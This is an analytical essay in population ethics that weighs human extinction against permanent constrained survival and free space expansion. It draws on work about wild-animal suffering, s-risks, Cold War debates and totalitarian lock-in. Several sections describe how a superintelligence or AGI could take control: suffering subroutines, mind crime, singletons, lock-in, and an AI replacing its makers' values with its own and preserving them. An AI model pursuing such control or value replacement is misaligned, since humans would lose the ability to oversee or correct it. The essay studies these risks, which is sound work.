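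People who count pleasure as well as suffering must ask whether wild animals' lives are bad on balance. Tomasik (2015), in *The importance of wild-animal suffering*, argues that they probably are, because many species have tens or hundreds of young at a time and most die early, often painfully. *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering* replies that nobody has shown this. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng once supported the same conclusion as Tomasik with an evolutionary model, but later helped to correct an error in it. The corrected model doesn't show whether suffering or enjoyment predominates.

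In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider a humanity that never leaves Earth and conclude that most welfare-based views would favour its survival. People do good by reducing the number of wild animals if those animals' lives are bad. If their lives are good, habitat loss counts against people, but people might eventually make up for some of it by improving the animals' lives, as they already do with vaccines. A cap on technology would make this much less likely.

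### Why a cap on technology can be an advantage

Tomasik doesn't conclude that a larger human population is better overall, because more people would probably develop advanced AI and settle space sooner. He thinks this could cause far more suffering than the larger population prevents among wild animals. This objection doesn't apply to people who can't build rockets or run vast numbers of digital minds.

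By one estimate that Sotala and Gloor cite, a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If only one in a trillion of them were in an unbearable condition, there would be ten trillion such minds. Their combined time in that condition over one year would be a hundred times the total in the standard example over 10,000 years.

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor argue for taking such s-risks seriously in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. In one of their examples, an event adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. The event counts as an s-risk even though only one being in ten billion is unhappy and the future might still be excellent on the total view.

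Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets for possible futures. A few tickets lead to utopia, and others to suffering on an unprecedented scale. Preventing extinction is worthwhile only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than the ratio a person requires. Althaus and Gloor expect it to be above one to one, perhaps well above, but they reject the million to one that some of their colleagues had suggested. At ten to one, someone who weighted suffering five times as heavily as happiness would still favor preventing extinction. Someone with a lexical threshold view wouldn't favor it at any ratio, unless survival also prevented enough extreme suffering elsewhere.

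They also argue that s-risks are more likely than they seem, because any one of many routes would be enough. Ten independent routes with a 3% chance each would give a 26% chance that at least one happened. The actual routes probably aren't independent, since most require powerful agents who don't care about suffering, so this calculation can mislead. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* accepts that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction.

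In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), Tomasik puts the chance that human settlement of space would cause more suffering than it prevented at about 70%. He considers how settlers might add to suffering by spreading wildlife to other planets or simulating evolution in detail, and how they might reduce it through "cosmic rescue missions" to planets that already have animals. But nobody has found such planets, and living things on a planet's surface capture only a tiny fraction of their star's energy. Settlers who used much more of that energy could run far more artificial minds than the number of animals they rescued, and even a low rate of suffering among those minds could outweigh the suffering the rescues prevented.

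These considerations make constrained survival look better than free expansion, but not better than extinction, which would also prevent humans from settling space.

### What a superintelligence could cause or prevent

Sotala and Gloor describe three ways a superintelligence could cause suffering on this scale. One is that it might build worker robots or programs that feel pain, which they call suffering subroutines, if pain turned out to be an efficient way to control behaviour. Pain prompts a specific response, such as escape, while joy encourages play and exploration, which the superintelligence may not want from its workers. A workforce designed for obedience could therefore feel a lot of pain and very little joy.

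A superintelligence might also commit mind crime, the mistreatment of conscious minds inside simulations. It could simulate people to study psychology, simulate the history of life, including all its suffering, or torture simulated minds to blackmail a rival that cares about them. An AI that protected only humans might still do any of this.

An AI's values could be nearly right but contain a terrible flaw. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams. An AI that learned its values from them could preserve the pain for the sake of propriety. Sotala and Gloor think a small mistake in a plan for utopia could lead to more suffering than goals quite unlike human ones. An AI with distorted human values might fill the universe with beings like us, which an AI indifferent to people would have no reason to do.

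A superintelligence that was a singleton (a single agency with the final say over the whole world) could also prevent suffering if it wanted to. Without one, competition might reward whoever used the most productive workers, even if those were anxious digital minds that never rested, and cruel people could use advanced technology to keep victims alive indefinitely or fill war games with characters that really suffer.

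Sotala and Gloor discuss Carl Shulman's argument for optimism. If civilisations can build minds designed for the most intense pleasure or pain possible, and both kinds require the same energy, even a slight tendency to kindness would produce more pleasure than pain. This reassures someone who weighs the two equally, but not someone who holds a lexical threshold view, because the minds built for pain would still exist.

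### Who holds power in each future

A power that can limit everyone else's technology for ten thousand years is probably a singleton already, or close to one. Its own technology isn't limited, so its plans for space matter more than its subjects' plans.

If an AI rules both in the future where humans survive and in the one where they go extinct, it may treat other minds the same way in each. In that case, leaving wild animals aside, constrained survival contains A + H and extinction contains A + D, where A is the suffering the AI causes among those other minds, H is the suffering of humans and their farmed animals under constraint, and D is the suffering of dying. A cancels out, leaving a difference of H − D, the same as when only Earth was counted, though this could be tiny compared with either total.

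The cancellation fails if keeping humans alive changes the AI's conduct at all. Ten trillion minds in unbearable conditions, each at −20 a year, add up to 200 trillion units of suffering a year around one star. If the presence of humans led the AI to reduce that suffering by 3% for one year, the reduction would offset the 6 trillion or so units that the people and their farmed animals suffer in 10,000 years. Keeping humans alive could also increase suffering, for instance if having living humans to study led the AI to simulate more of them.

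People may also confuse this effect with a sign of the AI's character. An AI that spares humans probably has the slight goodwill that Nesov describes, and may be kinder to other minds too. Futures in which humans survive could therefore contain less suffering elsewhere even if human survival did nothing to reduce it. Rescuing humans from an indifferent AI would not make it care about other minds. An AI with no interest in humans could still cause suffering. Tomasik points out that an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would need science, experiments and a great many capable robots, any of which might involve suffering.

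If the rulers are human and settle space themselves while keeping their subjects on Earth, the cap does not prevent suffering in space, whereas a pandemic that killed everyone, including the rulers, would stop the expansion. If the rulers stay on Earth too, space remains as empty as it would after extinction, unless someone else settles it.

### Whether free people would reduce suffering

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the main argument that human expansion would be good. They consider whether future people will want what present people would want after long reflection, something unrelated, or exactly the opposite. The last seems unlikely because, although sadists exist, far more people would rather see others happy. If future people also have powerful technology, they should deliberately create much more good than they create harm. Most of the harm would be a side effect, as it is in factory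 farming.

They also suggest that the universe may already contain suffering that humans could relieve. If humans don't settle space, another species or an AI might, probably with values further from our own. This possibility matters most to people who expect human expansion to be bad, because expansion by others may be worse.

Tomasik puts numbers on that last point. Suppose settlement by humane people scores −0.5 and settlement by aliens −1. Human settlement is then better if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 50%. But humans might lose control of their expansion to an AI as bad as the aliens. If the chance of that is also 50%, human settlement scores −0.75 on average, and the chance of aliens has to be above 75% for it to be better. People under lasting constraint couldn't keep anyone else out of space, so this argument favours free expansion over extinction but barely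 affects how constrained survival compares with extinction.

Critics with suffering-focused views reply that good intentions have often failed to prevent suffering. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to reduce the suffering people cause would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was about to spread. People may find it even harder to sympathise with digital minds than with chickens. A small chance of a huge mistake can also outweigh likely improvements on Earth. For example, if there were a one-in-a-million chance that people would spread wildlife to a million planets, the expected result would be an extra Earth's worth of wild animals.

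The critics add that suffering may be easier to produce than the things people value most, because a good life may need friendship, knowledge and real achievement together, while intense pain is terrible on its own. If so, careless expansion could create a lot of suffering and few good lives.

The disagreement is partly about how much future people will spend on aims they would endorse after reflection, compared with opposite aims. In a rough estimate of how much suffering humans might relieve elsewhere, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume a ratio of 40 to 1. The critics think 10 to 1 is the most one could justify, and at that ratio expansion causes more suffering than it relieves. Neither ratio is based on data. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that such estimates are fragile. When they extrapolate today's world into space, the result is positive if animals are weighted by their number of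 neurons, but negative if they are weighted by the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight.

Lasting constraint makes most of this dispute irrelevant. People under it could be as kind as Brauner and Grosse-Holz hope and still have no means of relieving suffering on other planets. They would also be able to do little of the damage that the critics fear.

### The dispute over happy AIs

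If AIs could be far happier than humans, the total view might favour replacing people with them. *Suicidal Compassion*, a September 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that many people in AI companies lean towards the total view and might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. It cites a paper by Shulman and Bostrom on "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that get much more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. It also cites estimates by the AI researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs would be morally superior, and another 5% because they think AIs would be fitter to survive.

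The commentary is right that, on the total view, it would be better to give AIs the resources that people use if AIs are conscious and can be much happier than people. Its case about what people in the companies would do is weaker. Critch's percentages are one researcher's estimates, and much of the other evidence is about which people married or lived together. AI Frontiers acknowledges that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. It also quotes Tom Davidson's remark that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, but notes that he was comparing AI rule with rule by one person, not with democracy.

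Shulman and Bostrom also describe a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. The commentary calls this a terrarium. If humans had no say in anything beyond it, it would be a comfortable form of constrained survival. On the total view, keeping the terrarium gives up at most one ten-thousandth of the possible value, so a utilitarian has little reason to object to it. But the total view also gives the terrarium little protection, because so little value is at stake. If ending human life raised the chance of a happy AI civilisation from 50% to 51%, the gain would be far larger than the sacrifice involved in keeping the terrarium, and the total view would favour extinction.

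Strict negative utilitarians would reject the reason for this trade because they see no value in creating blissful AIs. They might still prefer extinction, to prevent human suffering, but they would rather no AI civilisation followed. If the AIs turned out not to be conscious, the trade would have sacrificed every human life for nothing, even on the total view.

### Ranking the three futures

Suppose the following:

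- Only suffering counts, and extinction is painless.
- Insects feel nothing, and other wild animals suffer equally in all three futures.
- Nobody settles space after extinction or under constraint, including the rulers.
- Free people settle space and cause more suffering there than they relieve, with one mind in a trillion in an unbearable condition.

Extinction ranks first, with a score of 0. Constrained survival scores about −6 trillion over 10,000 years, including farmed land animals at the weight used above. Free expansion ranks last because it adds 200 trillion units of suffering a year around a single star. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

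| Changed assumption | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Extinction | Constrained survival | Free expansion |
| An insect's year contains a millionth of the suffering in a bad human year | Constrained survival | Extinction | Free expansion |
| An AI settles space unless free people do, and causes more suffering than they would | Free expansion | Extinction | Constrained survival |
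| Free people relieve more suffering in space than they cause anywhere | Free expansion | Extinction | Constrained survival |
| Happiness counts, but suffering weighs five times as much | Free expansion | Extinction | Constrained survival |
| Happiness and suffering weigh the same | Free expansion | Constrained survival | Extinction |

Only the last change reverses the whole order. When happiness counts as much as suffering, constrained survival scores about +3 trillion after subtracting the farms, and free expansion scores vastly more. If suffering counts five times as much, free expansion still comes first as long as less than about 1% of its time is unbearable and the rest is good. Constrained survival then drops to last place because its happiness no longer outweighs its suffering.

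Constrained survival ranks first only if insects suffer, and nobody knows whether they do. If they do, and if the weight of a millionth is right, people prevent 140 trillion units of insect suffering and add about 6 trillion units through their own suffering and that of their farmed animals. At that weight, someone who ranks futures by expected suffering would prefer constrained survival to extinction if the chance that insects suffer is above about 4%.

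## Whether the constraint can end

The standard example holds conditions fixed for 10,000 years, so the people in it are never freed or made worse off. A real regime might soften, fall or become far crueller. During the Cold War, several philosophers argued about how much the possibility of such changes matters. It seemed then that the West might have to choose between worldwide Soviet rule and a nuclear war that killed everyone.

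### Soviet rule or nuclear war

In February 1958, *Time*, as quoted in *Christianity Today*, attributed to the British philosopher Bertrand Russell and the writer Philip Toynbee the view that nuclear disarmament would probably bring Communist domination, but that this was preferable to the prospect of nuclear war. Russell, who campaigned against nuclear weapons, debated the choice with the American philosopher Sidney Hook that May and July in *The New Leader*, a New York magazine.

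Russell later explained the reasoning in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*. He argued that nobody knows the future, and that it may be "immensely better than the past" as long as humans survive. His example was the Mongol empire, where only a generation separated the horrible times of Genghis Khan from the admirable times of Kublai Khan. He admitted that Hook could have cited plenty of opposite cases, so history couldn't settle the matter. He then argued that any chance of a better world depends on hope, which was a reason to prefer survival. He wrote that this "was not a logical argument", but he thought most people would find it convincing.

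Part of the argument has logical force, because domination, unlike extinction, leaves room for later improvement. But it also leaves room for things to get worse, as Russell's contrary cases would show.

According to Russell, Hook thought human extinction would be better than Soviet world rule, but Hook's 1962 case against surrender didn't depend on that view. In *The Cold War and the West*, a symposium in *Partisan Review*, Hook (1962) called it "patently absurd" to think that nuclear war and surrender were the only alternatives. He thought the balance of terror could last until both sides disarmed under proper controls. He also argued that surrender might not secure survival, because the Chinese Communists might turn on the Kremlin once they had nuclear weapons, and the West could end up "both Red and Dead". Finally, he denied that a nuclear war would probably destroy mankind.

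Hook criticised people who claimed that life under any conditions is better than non-existence. One can reject that claim and still think that life under Soviet rule would be better than non-existence.

Someone with that opinion could also have supported Hook's policy. Suppose that a free future is worth 100, Soviet world rule 50 and extinction 0. Surrender is worth 50 at best. Resistance that leads either to freedom or to extinction is worth more than 50 if the chance of extinction is below 50%. Much of the dispute was therefore about probabilities.

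Some people who favoured surrender argued that Khrushchev was milder than Stalin. Hook replied that they obviously wouldn't have resisted even if Stalin had still been alive and threatening the West with rockets. If extinction is the greatest evil, it makes no difference how bad the regime is. Hook added that those who died resisting Hitler could ask why anyone had expected them to fight evils that others now found tolerable. These are good objections to people who value survival above everything else. They are weaker against Russell's argument, which relies on the chance that domination will give way to something better, because that chance can differ from one regime to another.

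In October 1945, Russell wrote in the British magazine *Cavalcade* that he would choose the chaos of an atomic war over universal domination by a government like that of the Nazis. This is compatible with his later opinion, because the few atomic bombs of 1945 couldn't have killed everyone. Bousquet (2024) argues in *Nuclear existentialism* that human self-extinction became conceivable only with the hydrogen bomb and the growth of the American and Soviet arsenals by the mid-1960s. Hook's doubts about extinction were therefore more reasonable in 1962 than they may sound now.

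Karl Jaspers, a German philosopher who had lived under the Nazis, argued that surrender could take away what makes life worth living. According to Bousquet, Jaspers's *The Future of Mankind* (1958) treats nuclear war and totalitarian rule as equal dangers. Jaspers believed that people could rightly stake their lives "for the sake of the life that is worth living", and that such a life requires freedom. He therefore rejected any attempt to get rid of the bomb "at the cost of eliminating a truly human life".

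In a passage from *The Question of German Guilt*, reproduced in Printculture's *Spoken in 1945*, Jaspers also considered how long total rule might last. He pointed out that other countries could free Germany from outside. If a dictatorship like Hitler's took over the English-speaking world, there would be no outside left, and he thought liberation from within impossible. He granted that nobody could keep humans enslaved forever, but found this a very distant comfort, much like the idea that everything possible happens eventually if time is infinite.

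The political theorist Hannah Arendt, whose work on totalitarianism influenced Jaspers, objected to treating the death of humanity like the death of one person. In February 1958 the journal *Worldview* reported, in *To the Summit*, her view that a man may choose between liberty and death for himself but not for the whole human race. In the same symposium as Hook, Arendt (1962) argued that risking your own life for your country's freedom and for later generations is very different from risking the existence of the species. Hans Morgenthau, a scholar of international relations, gave a related reason. As Bousquet describes it, a sacrifice loses its meaning if no society survives to benefit from it or remember it. Arendt's point is about what people may risk, and it doesn't establish that extinction is the worse outcome.

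Arendt did not accept "better red than dead" either, which she thought could only mean signing one's own death sentence in advance. She believed that those who said they preferred death actually expected civilisation to survive the war, while those who said they preferred Soviet rule expected that slavery wouldn't be so bad and that freedom wouldn't vanish from the earth forever. She called this "reckless optimism on both sides". If she was right, few people in the debate had compared permanent total rule with certain extinction, because both sides had imagined a milder version of the outcome they said they would accept.

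### The Soviet collapse as evidence

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, 33 years after the debate in *The New Leader* and 74 years after the revolution. Its control of Eastern Europe had ended about two years earlier, mostly without violence. Soviet rule was therefore not permanent, which fits Russell's hope that a terrible regime can give way to something better.

The regime had also changed long before it fell. In *On Revolution*, Arendt describes a sequence "from Lenin's one-party dictatorship to Stalin's totalitarianism" and then to Khrushchev's attempts at enlightened despotism. Within about forty years, the regime became much worse under Stalin and then much better under Khrushchev, and only the second change supports Russell's case.

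The collapse didn't test the case Russell and Hook were debating, in which the Soviet Union ruled the whole world. Hook gave several reasons to expect resistance to fail under such rule. Resistance to Hitler had depended on other countries that were still free or hostile to him. A Communist dictatorship would set up its own underground movement to trap real opponents. And if it had the only nuclear weapons, it could threaten to destroy any community that sheltered rebels.

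Hook hoped instead that people in the Communist world would free themselves, with a strong free society beyond Soviet borders acting as "a source of infection". The events of 1989 and 1991 came closer to this than to Russell's hope of recovery from world rule. Soviet citizens listened to foreign broadcasts despite the jamming, East Germans watched West German television, and Soviet leaders could see how far their economy had fallen behind. The collapse of Communist rule is therefore good evidence that a totalitarian state can fail when it has freer and richer rivals, but weak evidence about whether a state with no rivals would fail.

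North Korea shows that even rivals may not be enough to end a regime. Its regime has lasted since 1948, longer than the Soviet Union existed, although it borders South Korea, a rich democracy. It has kept most of its people away from outside influences, and power has twice passed from father to son.

The peaceful end of the Cold War also doesn't prove that Hook's policy was safe. Nuclear war might have been very unlikely, or the world might have been lucky, and one outcome isn't enough to tell whether the chance of war was 1% or 40%.

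### What would make a regime permanent

Both the Soviet Union and China became less totalitarian after a dominant leader died. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this is the main weakness of totalitarian regimes, and he studies what might remove it in *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008). Econlib (2005) published extracts from an earlier version.

Caplan writes in the Econlib extracts that "succession is the key to longevity" for such a regime, because it needs successors who still believe in the system. If they learn from abroad, they might lose that belief, but if the regime shields them from foreign ideas, it risks falling dangerously behind its rivals. A regime that ruled the whole world would escape this dilemma because it would have no rivals. Caplan therefore considers anything that helps solve the problem of succession the main technological danger, and movement towards world government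 the main political danger.

Several technologies could help a totalitarian government last. Rulers who could extend their own lives might not need successors for centuries, and other rulers could use brain scans or genetic screening to choose loyal successors. Caplan guesses that there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He thinks the risk depends heavily on whether rival countries remain. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one.

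Other countries also give people somewhere to go. The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues, in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, that people harmed by a world government couldn't "vote with their feet" against it. Emigration can also help those who stay. In 1989, the flight of East Germans through Hungary helped bring down the East German government.

AI could remove the problem of succession altogether. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could make a set of values last for millions of years or longer. Their argument has several steps:

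1. Rulers could store a detailed record of their values digitally, or perhaps a working copy of a human mind. With many copies and error correction, almost none of the information would ever be lost.
2. AI systems could apply those values to new situations. If one of them began to drift, others could compare it with the original and reset it.
3. AI systems could do the work of officials, soldiers and police, so the regime would no longer depend on people who might change their minds.
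4. Backups in many places could protect the regime from natural disasters, and overwhelming economic and military power could protect it from rebels.

The argument is about what would be possible and doesn't show that anyone will do it. It also assumes that people can build AI that reliably follows the values they give it. If they can't, an AI might replace its makers' values with its own and then preserve those just as carefully.

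Before that report appeared, Holden Karnofsky called his discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, partly because no in-depth technical report supported it. The report provides much of what was missing by describing how lock-in could work, but no one has yet seen a regime built this way.

What stays fixed depends on the definition of lock-in. *What is lock-in* reports a definition from Riedel that requires an AGI singleton whose values don't change. It also gives a broader definition that covers any feature of the world that will very probably last for a very long time. On the broader definition, human powerlessness could be locked in even if the rulers' other values kept changing. People might then go from comfort to neglect and back without ever gaining any power.

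Stable values would also prevent some changes for the worse, because the loyal successor who never softens would never become crueller either. Lock-in protects people whose rulers are kind, as in Nesov's comfortable future, but it takes away the best hope of people ruled by fear, which is that a later ruler will soften.

A human regime that limits its own technology as well as everyone else's would find it harder to make the constraint permanent. If it froze technology at the level of 1800, its rulers would die at normal ages and depend on human soldiers and officials. The danger of a permanent constraint is greater if the rulers keep advanced technology for themselves or are AIs that don't age.

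### A model of recovery and deterioration

A simple model can combine the chance that people regain their freedom with the chance that something worse happens. Let v be the value of one year of constrained survival. Each year, there is a chance r that people recover their freedom, a chance e that they go extinct, and a chance h that conditions turn far worse. F is the total value of the free future after recovery, H is the total value of the far worse future, and extinction counts as zero. The expected value of constrained survival, V, is then

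V = v + rF + hH + (1 − r − e − h)V.

The last term covers the case in which nothing changes, so that people face the same prospects again the next year. Solving for V gives

V = (v + rF + hH)/(r + e + h).

In the standard example, v is +0.59 billion. Suppose that r and e are each 1 in 1,000, h is 1 in 10,000, and F is zero, so that the value of survival includes no benefit from a free future. Constraint then lasts about 476 years on average. It has a 48% chance of ending in recovery, a 48% chance of ending in extinction and a 5% chance of giving way to something far worse (figures are rounded). If H were also zero, V would be about +281 billion.

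V becomes negative once H falls below −5,900 billion, because

0.59 billion + (1/10,000) × (−5,900 billion) = 0.

One billion people living at an average of −5.9 a year for 1,000 years would reach that level. To produce that average, about a third of their time would have to be unbearable if the rest were good. Each year under constraint carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of entering such a future, which is enough to cancel all the value of constrained survival.

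If F is zero, r and e affect the size of V but not its sign. A higher chance of recovery or extinction shortens the expected time under constraint, which leaves less time both for good years and for things to go badly wrong.

Counting the value of freedom changes the result a great deal. The free future used earlier to test suffering-focused views, in which one billion people live for 10,000 years with very little suffering, is worth about 9,410 billion on the total view. A 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching it adds 9.41 billion to the value of each year under constraint, about sixteen times the value of the year itself. Survival would then be worse than extinction only if H fell below −100,000 billion. In its strongest version, Russell's argument is that even a small yearly chance of recovery can be worth more than everything that happens in the meantime.

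But Jaspers was right to call the eventual end of tyranny a distant comfort, because recovery may come too late. Suppose r is only one in a million and the other chances stay the same. Recovery would be certain eventually if nothing else could happen, but extinction or deterioration would almost always come first. The chance that people ever regained their freedom would be about 0.09%.

In the model, r is also constant and known. In practice, people would learn about r from how long the regime lasted. Suppose the regime is equally likely to be permanent or to leave people a 2% chance of escape each year. If it still controls them after 200 years, the probability that it is permanent has risen to about 98%. At the outset, the chance of recovery within 200 years is 49%, but using the average yearly chance of 1% throughout would give 87%. Treating an uncertain yearly chance as a constant average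 can therefore greatly overstate the chance of recovery.

### When hope of recovery counts against survival

Whether a chance of recovery makes survival more valuable depends on how a moral view scores the free future. The table shows three views, assuming a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of extinction and no chance of deterioration. The free future is the one described above, and all values are in billions.

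| View | One year under constraint | Free future | Survival with no chance of recovery | Survival with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | +0.59 | +9,410 | +590 | +5,000 |
| Weighted view, factor of 5 | −0.61 | +7,850 | −610 | +3,620 |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | −0.30 | −390 | −300 | −345 |

A chance of recovery makes survival under constraint, which the total view already counts as good, even better on that view, and it can make survival better than extinction on the weighted view. Someone who weights suffering five times as heavily as happiness would prefer extinction to constraint with no chance of recovery, but would prefer survival if the yearly chance were above about 1 in 13,000. At that rate, people would have about a 7% chance of regaining their freedom before they went extinct.

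Under strict negative utilitarianism, the chance of recovery makes survival slightly worse. Recovery greatly improves people's lives, but it also allows many more people to live, so total suffering rises. A free year contains only about an eighth as much suffering as a constrained one, but the free future lasts 10,000 years, whereas constraint without recovery lasts 1,000 years on average before extinction ends it. If the free future lasted less than about 7,700 years, recovery would reduce total suffering.

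A risk of deterioration can make recovery valuable even on this view. Suppose h is 1 in 10,000 and the far worse future is the one in which a third of the time is unbearable for 1,000 years, which adds about 6,570 billion units of suffering. Raising the chance of recovery from zero to 1 in 1,000 then improves the expected total from −870 billion to −641 billion, because people often escape before things get far worse. Painless extinction scores zero, so it still ranks higher in both cases.

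The chance of recovery can also reverse a suffering-focused ranking that favours constrained survival. At the insect weight used earlier, human presence prevents a net 13.4 billion units of suffering a year. Recovery could lead people to settle space and cause 200 trillion units, the amount estimated for one year around one star. If it did, a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of recovery would add 200 billion units of expected suffering to each year under constraint. Extinction would then be better than constrained survival, provided nobody else settled space.

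On views that count only people now alive, most of the hope of recovery is irrelevant because they would probably die before it came. If the yearly chance of recovery is 1 in 1,000, someone with forty years left to live has about a 4% chance of seeing it. Russell's hope therefore matters most to those who care about people not yet born, and it supports survival only if those future people's lives would be good enough to count in favour of survival.

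Lexical threshold views can favour a regime that never ends over one that might. Suppose a regime has locked in mild constraint, with reliable medicine and no chance that anyone will ever suffer beyond the threshold. Recovery would give people back their freedom but also create some chance, however small, of a life of unbearable suffering. If no amount of happiness can make up for such a life, or even for a small chance of one, the view favours keeping the constraint forever.

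## Views on which human lives or humanity's continuation add value

Extinction might be bad because many people would never get to live, or because humanity itself would end. On the total view, every life worth living improves the world, however many there have been already. On this view, constrained survival is worth +5.9 trillion in the standard example, which makes it far better than extinction.

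### The total view and lost potential

The 133 billion lives in the standard example are far fewer than some writers hope for. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, quote Bostrom's conservative estimate that humanity could have at least 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length, about 75,000 times as many. Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ lives if a billion people lived on it at any time for another billion years.

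If those 10¹⁶ lives were worth about 71 units each, like those in the free future described earlier, constrained survival would preserve less than a thousandth of one percent of that value, and extinction would preserve none. People who stress lost potential therefore have reason to treat the two as nearly equal losses. But if constrained survival is the best option available, the total view still favours it over extinction by 5.9 trillion units.

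The losses are nearly equal because 10,000 years is so short compared with a billion, not because of the constraint. A billion people living in the same constrained conditions for the whole billion years would have about 63% of the value of a billion free people over that time.

The comparison also assumes that free people would last that long. *High risk, low reward* tests this assumption with a simple model. If a century of human life is worth v, and humanity faces the same risk of extinction r in every century, the expected value of the future is

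v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, compared with nearly a thousand centuries at a risk of 0.1%.

For one billion free people, four centuries are worth about 376 billion units, much less than the 5.9 trillion of secure constrained survival. The free population would have better prospects only if its risk were below about 1.6% per century, or about 14% if it numbered ten billion. Many writers expect the risk to be high for a few centuries and then become very low, which would make a free future enormously valuable again. The paper argues that this expectation has little support.

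### Lives barely worth living

On the total view, only the sum of well-being matters, so for any population of people with very good lives, some larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. He pictured the people in the larger population as never suffering but having only "muzak and potatoes".

Rulers could provide lives of muzak and potatoes indefinitely. If they kept a billion people alive at a time, each with a life worth +1 in total, the sum would overtake the free future's +9.41 trillion after about 706,000 years. On the total view, a million years of such lives under constraint would therefore be better than ten thousand years in which the same number of people at a time flourished in freedom.

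Wild animals raise a similar problem. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that people may displace far larger numbers of animals whose lives are slightly worth living. By the earlier estimate, the people in the standard example would prevent about 1.4 × 10²⁰ insect-years. If each insect-year were worth 1/24,000,000 of a good human year, the loss would cancel the +5.9 trillion, and extinction would be about as good as survival on the total view.

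### A critical level

A critical-level view avoids the repugnant conclusion by setting a higher standard for new lives. It subtracts a fixed level c from each person's lifetime welfare w before adding up the results:

value = Σ(w − c).

If c is 50, a life worth +1 counts as −49, so no number of such lives can make up for the loss of a flourishing population.

But the average life in the standard example is worth about 44, so it also falls short. Each life counts as roughly −6, and together they come to about −770 billion, which makes constrained survival worse than extinction. In the spread variant, every person has a life worth living, with about 67 good years, but every birth still makes the world worse. In the concentrated variant, 99% of people have lives worth about +60, which count in favour of survival, but the 1% who suffer from birth to death outweigh them.

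The result depends on the level, as the table shows. Values are in billions, and the free and constrained futures have the same population and duration.

| Critical level | Constrained survival | Free future |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the total view) | +5,900 | +9,410 |
| 20 | +3,230 | +6,740 |
| 50 | −770 | +2,740 |
| 75 | −4,100 | −590 |

A level of 50 is demanding, since a life of 75 good years with nothing bad in it would score only 75. Someone who chose 20 would rule out muzak and potatoes and still prefer constrained survival to extinction. But they would have to accept a milder version of the repugnant conclusion, in which enough lives worth just over 20 are better than any given number of excellent ones. Lowering the level makes survival easier to defend but brings back more of the repugnant conclusion, which the level was meant to avoid and which returns in full at zero.

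Raising the level also creates a problem. At 50, the spread variant counts as −770 billion, while 400 million lives of unbroken agony, at −1,500 each, count as −620 billion. Creating those 400 million lives would therefore be less bad than creating 133 billion people with mostly good lives. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion, and it seems at least as hard to accept as the repugnant conclusion.

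The level applies only to new people. People already alive exist in both futures, so any further good years they have count in full. At a level of 50, the best outcome under the spread variant's constraint would be for people to live out their lives and have no children.

The length of lives also matters. Mogensen explains that some defenders of a critical level want to give weight to longevity. On their view, one life worth 10 is better than two lives half as long, each worth 5. If people under constraint lived for 85 years instead of 75, with the same mix of good and bad time, their lives would be worth just over 50. Survival would then be slightly better than extinction, even though the total would still be 10 trillion person-years.

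Mogensen argues that very few animals have lives good enough to reach a level that avoids the repugnant conclusion. If the same level applied to animals, the world would be better with hardly any of them, and humans would deserve credit for destroying wildlife. The economist Charles Blackorby and colleagues propose a lower level for species whose lives are less unified over time. But if the level for ants is zero, enough ants with lives barely worth living would be better than any number of happy people.

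The theories of deeper goods described earlier, which give each life two scores, also avoid the repugnant conclusion.

### Averages

On an averaging view, a population is better if the lives in it are better on average. Suppose about 120 billion people have lived so far and their lives were worth +20 on average. Adding the lives in the standard example would raise the average to about 33, so survival would be better than extinction. If past lives averaged +50, survival would lower the average to about 47, and extinction would be better. The result therefore depends on how well people lived thousands of years ago, which is hard to know and seems irrelevant.

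Variable value theories are a compromise between total and average views. They multiply average welfare by a number that rises with population size but eventually levels off, so additional people matter a lot when there are few people and very little when there are many. Mogensen reports a proof by Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas that, when a large enough population exists whatever one does, average and variable value theories both work roughly like a critical-level view, with the critical level set at the average welfare of that population.

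If that population includes all the animals that have ever lived, and most of them had bad lives, the level could be below zero. Adding people whose lives were not worth living could then improve the world, as long as they were less miserable than the average animal. Parfit objects to averaging views with a case much like rule by fear, in which sadistic tyrants torment nearly everyone and truthfully promise that any children will suffer slightly less than their parents. An averaging view implies that having the children would be better, which most population ethicists find absurd.

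Other people may find it less absurd. Mogensen reports that participants in the research by Caviola and colleagues tended to approve of adding unhappy people to concrete examples of populations if doing so raised the average. When the researchers asked the question in general terms, participants leaned slightly towards disapproval.

### Adding happy people as neutral

According to the procreation asymmetry, adding a miserable life makes things worse, but adding a happy life does not make them better. Many people find this plausible in ordinary cases. A couple who know that their child would be in constant agony have a strong reason not to conceive, while a couple who would have a happy child don't seem to do anything wrong by not having one.

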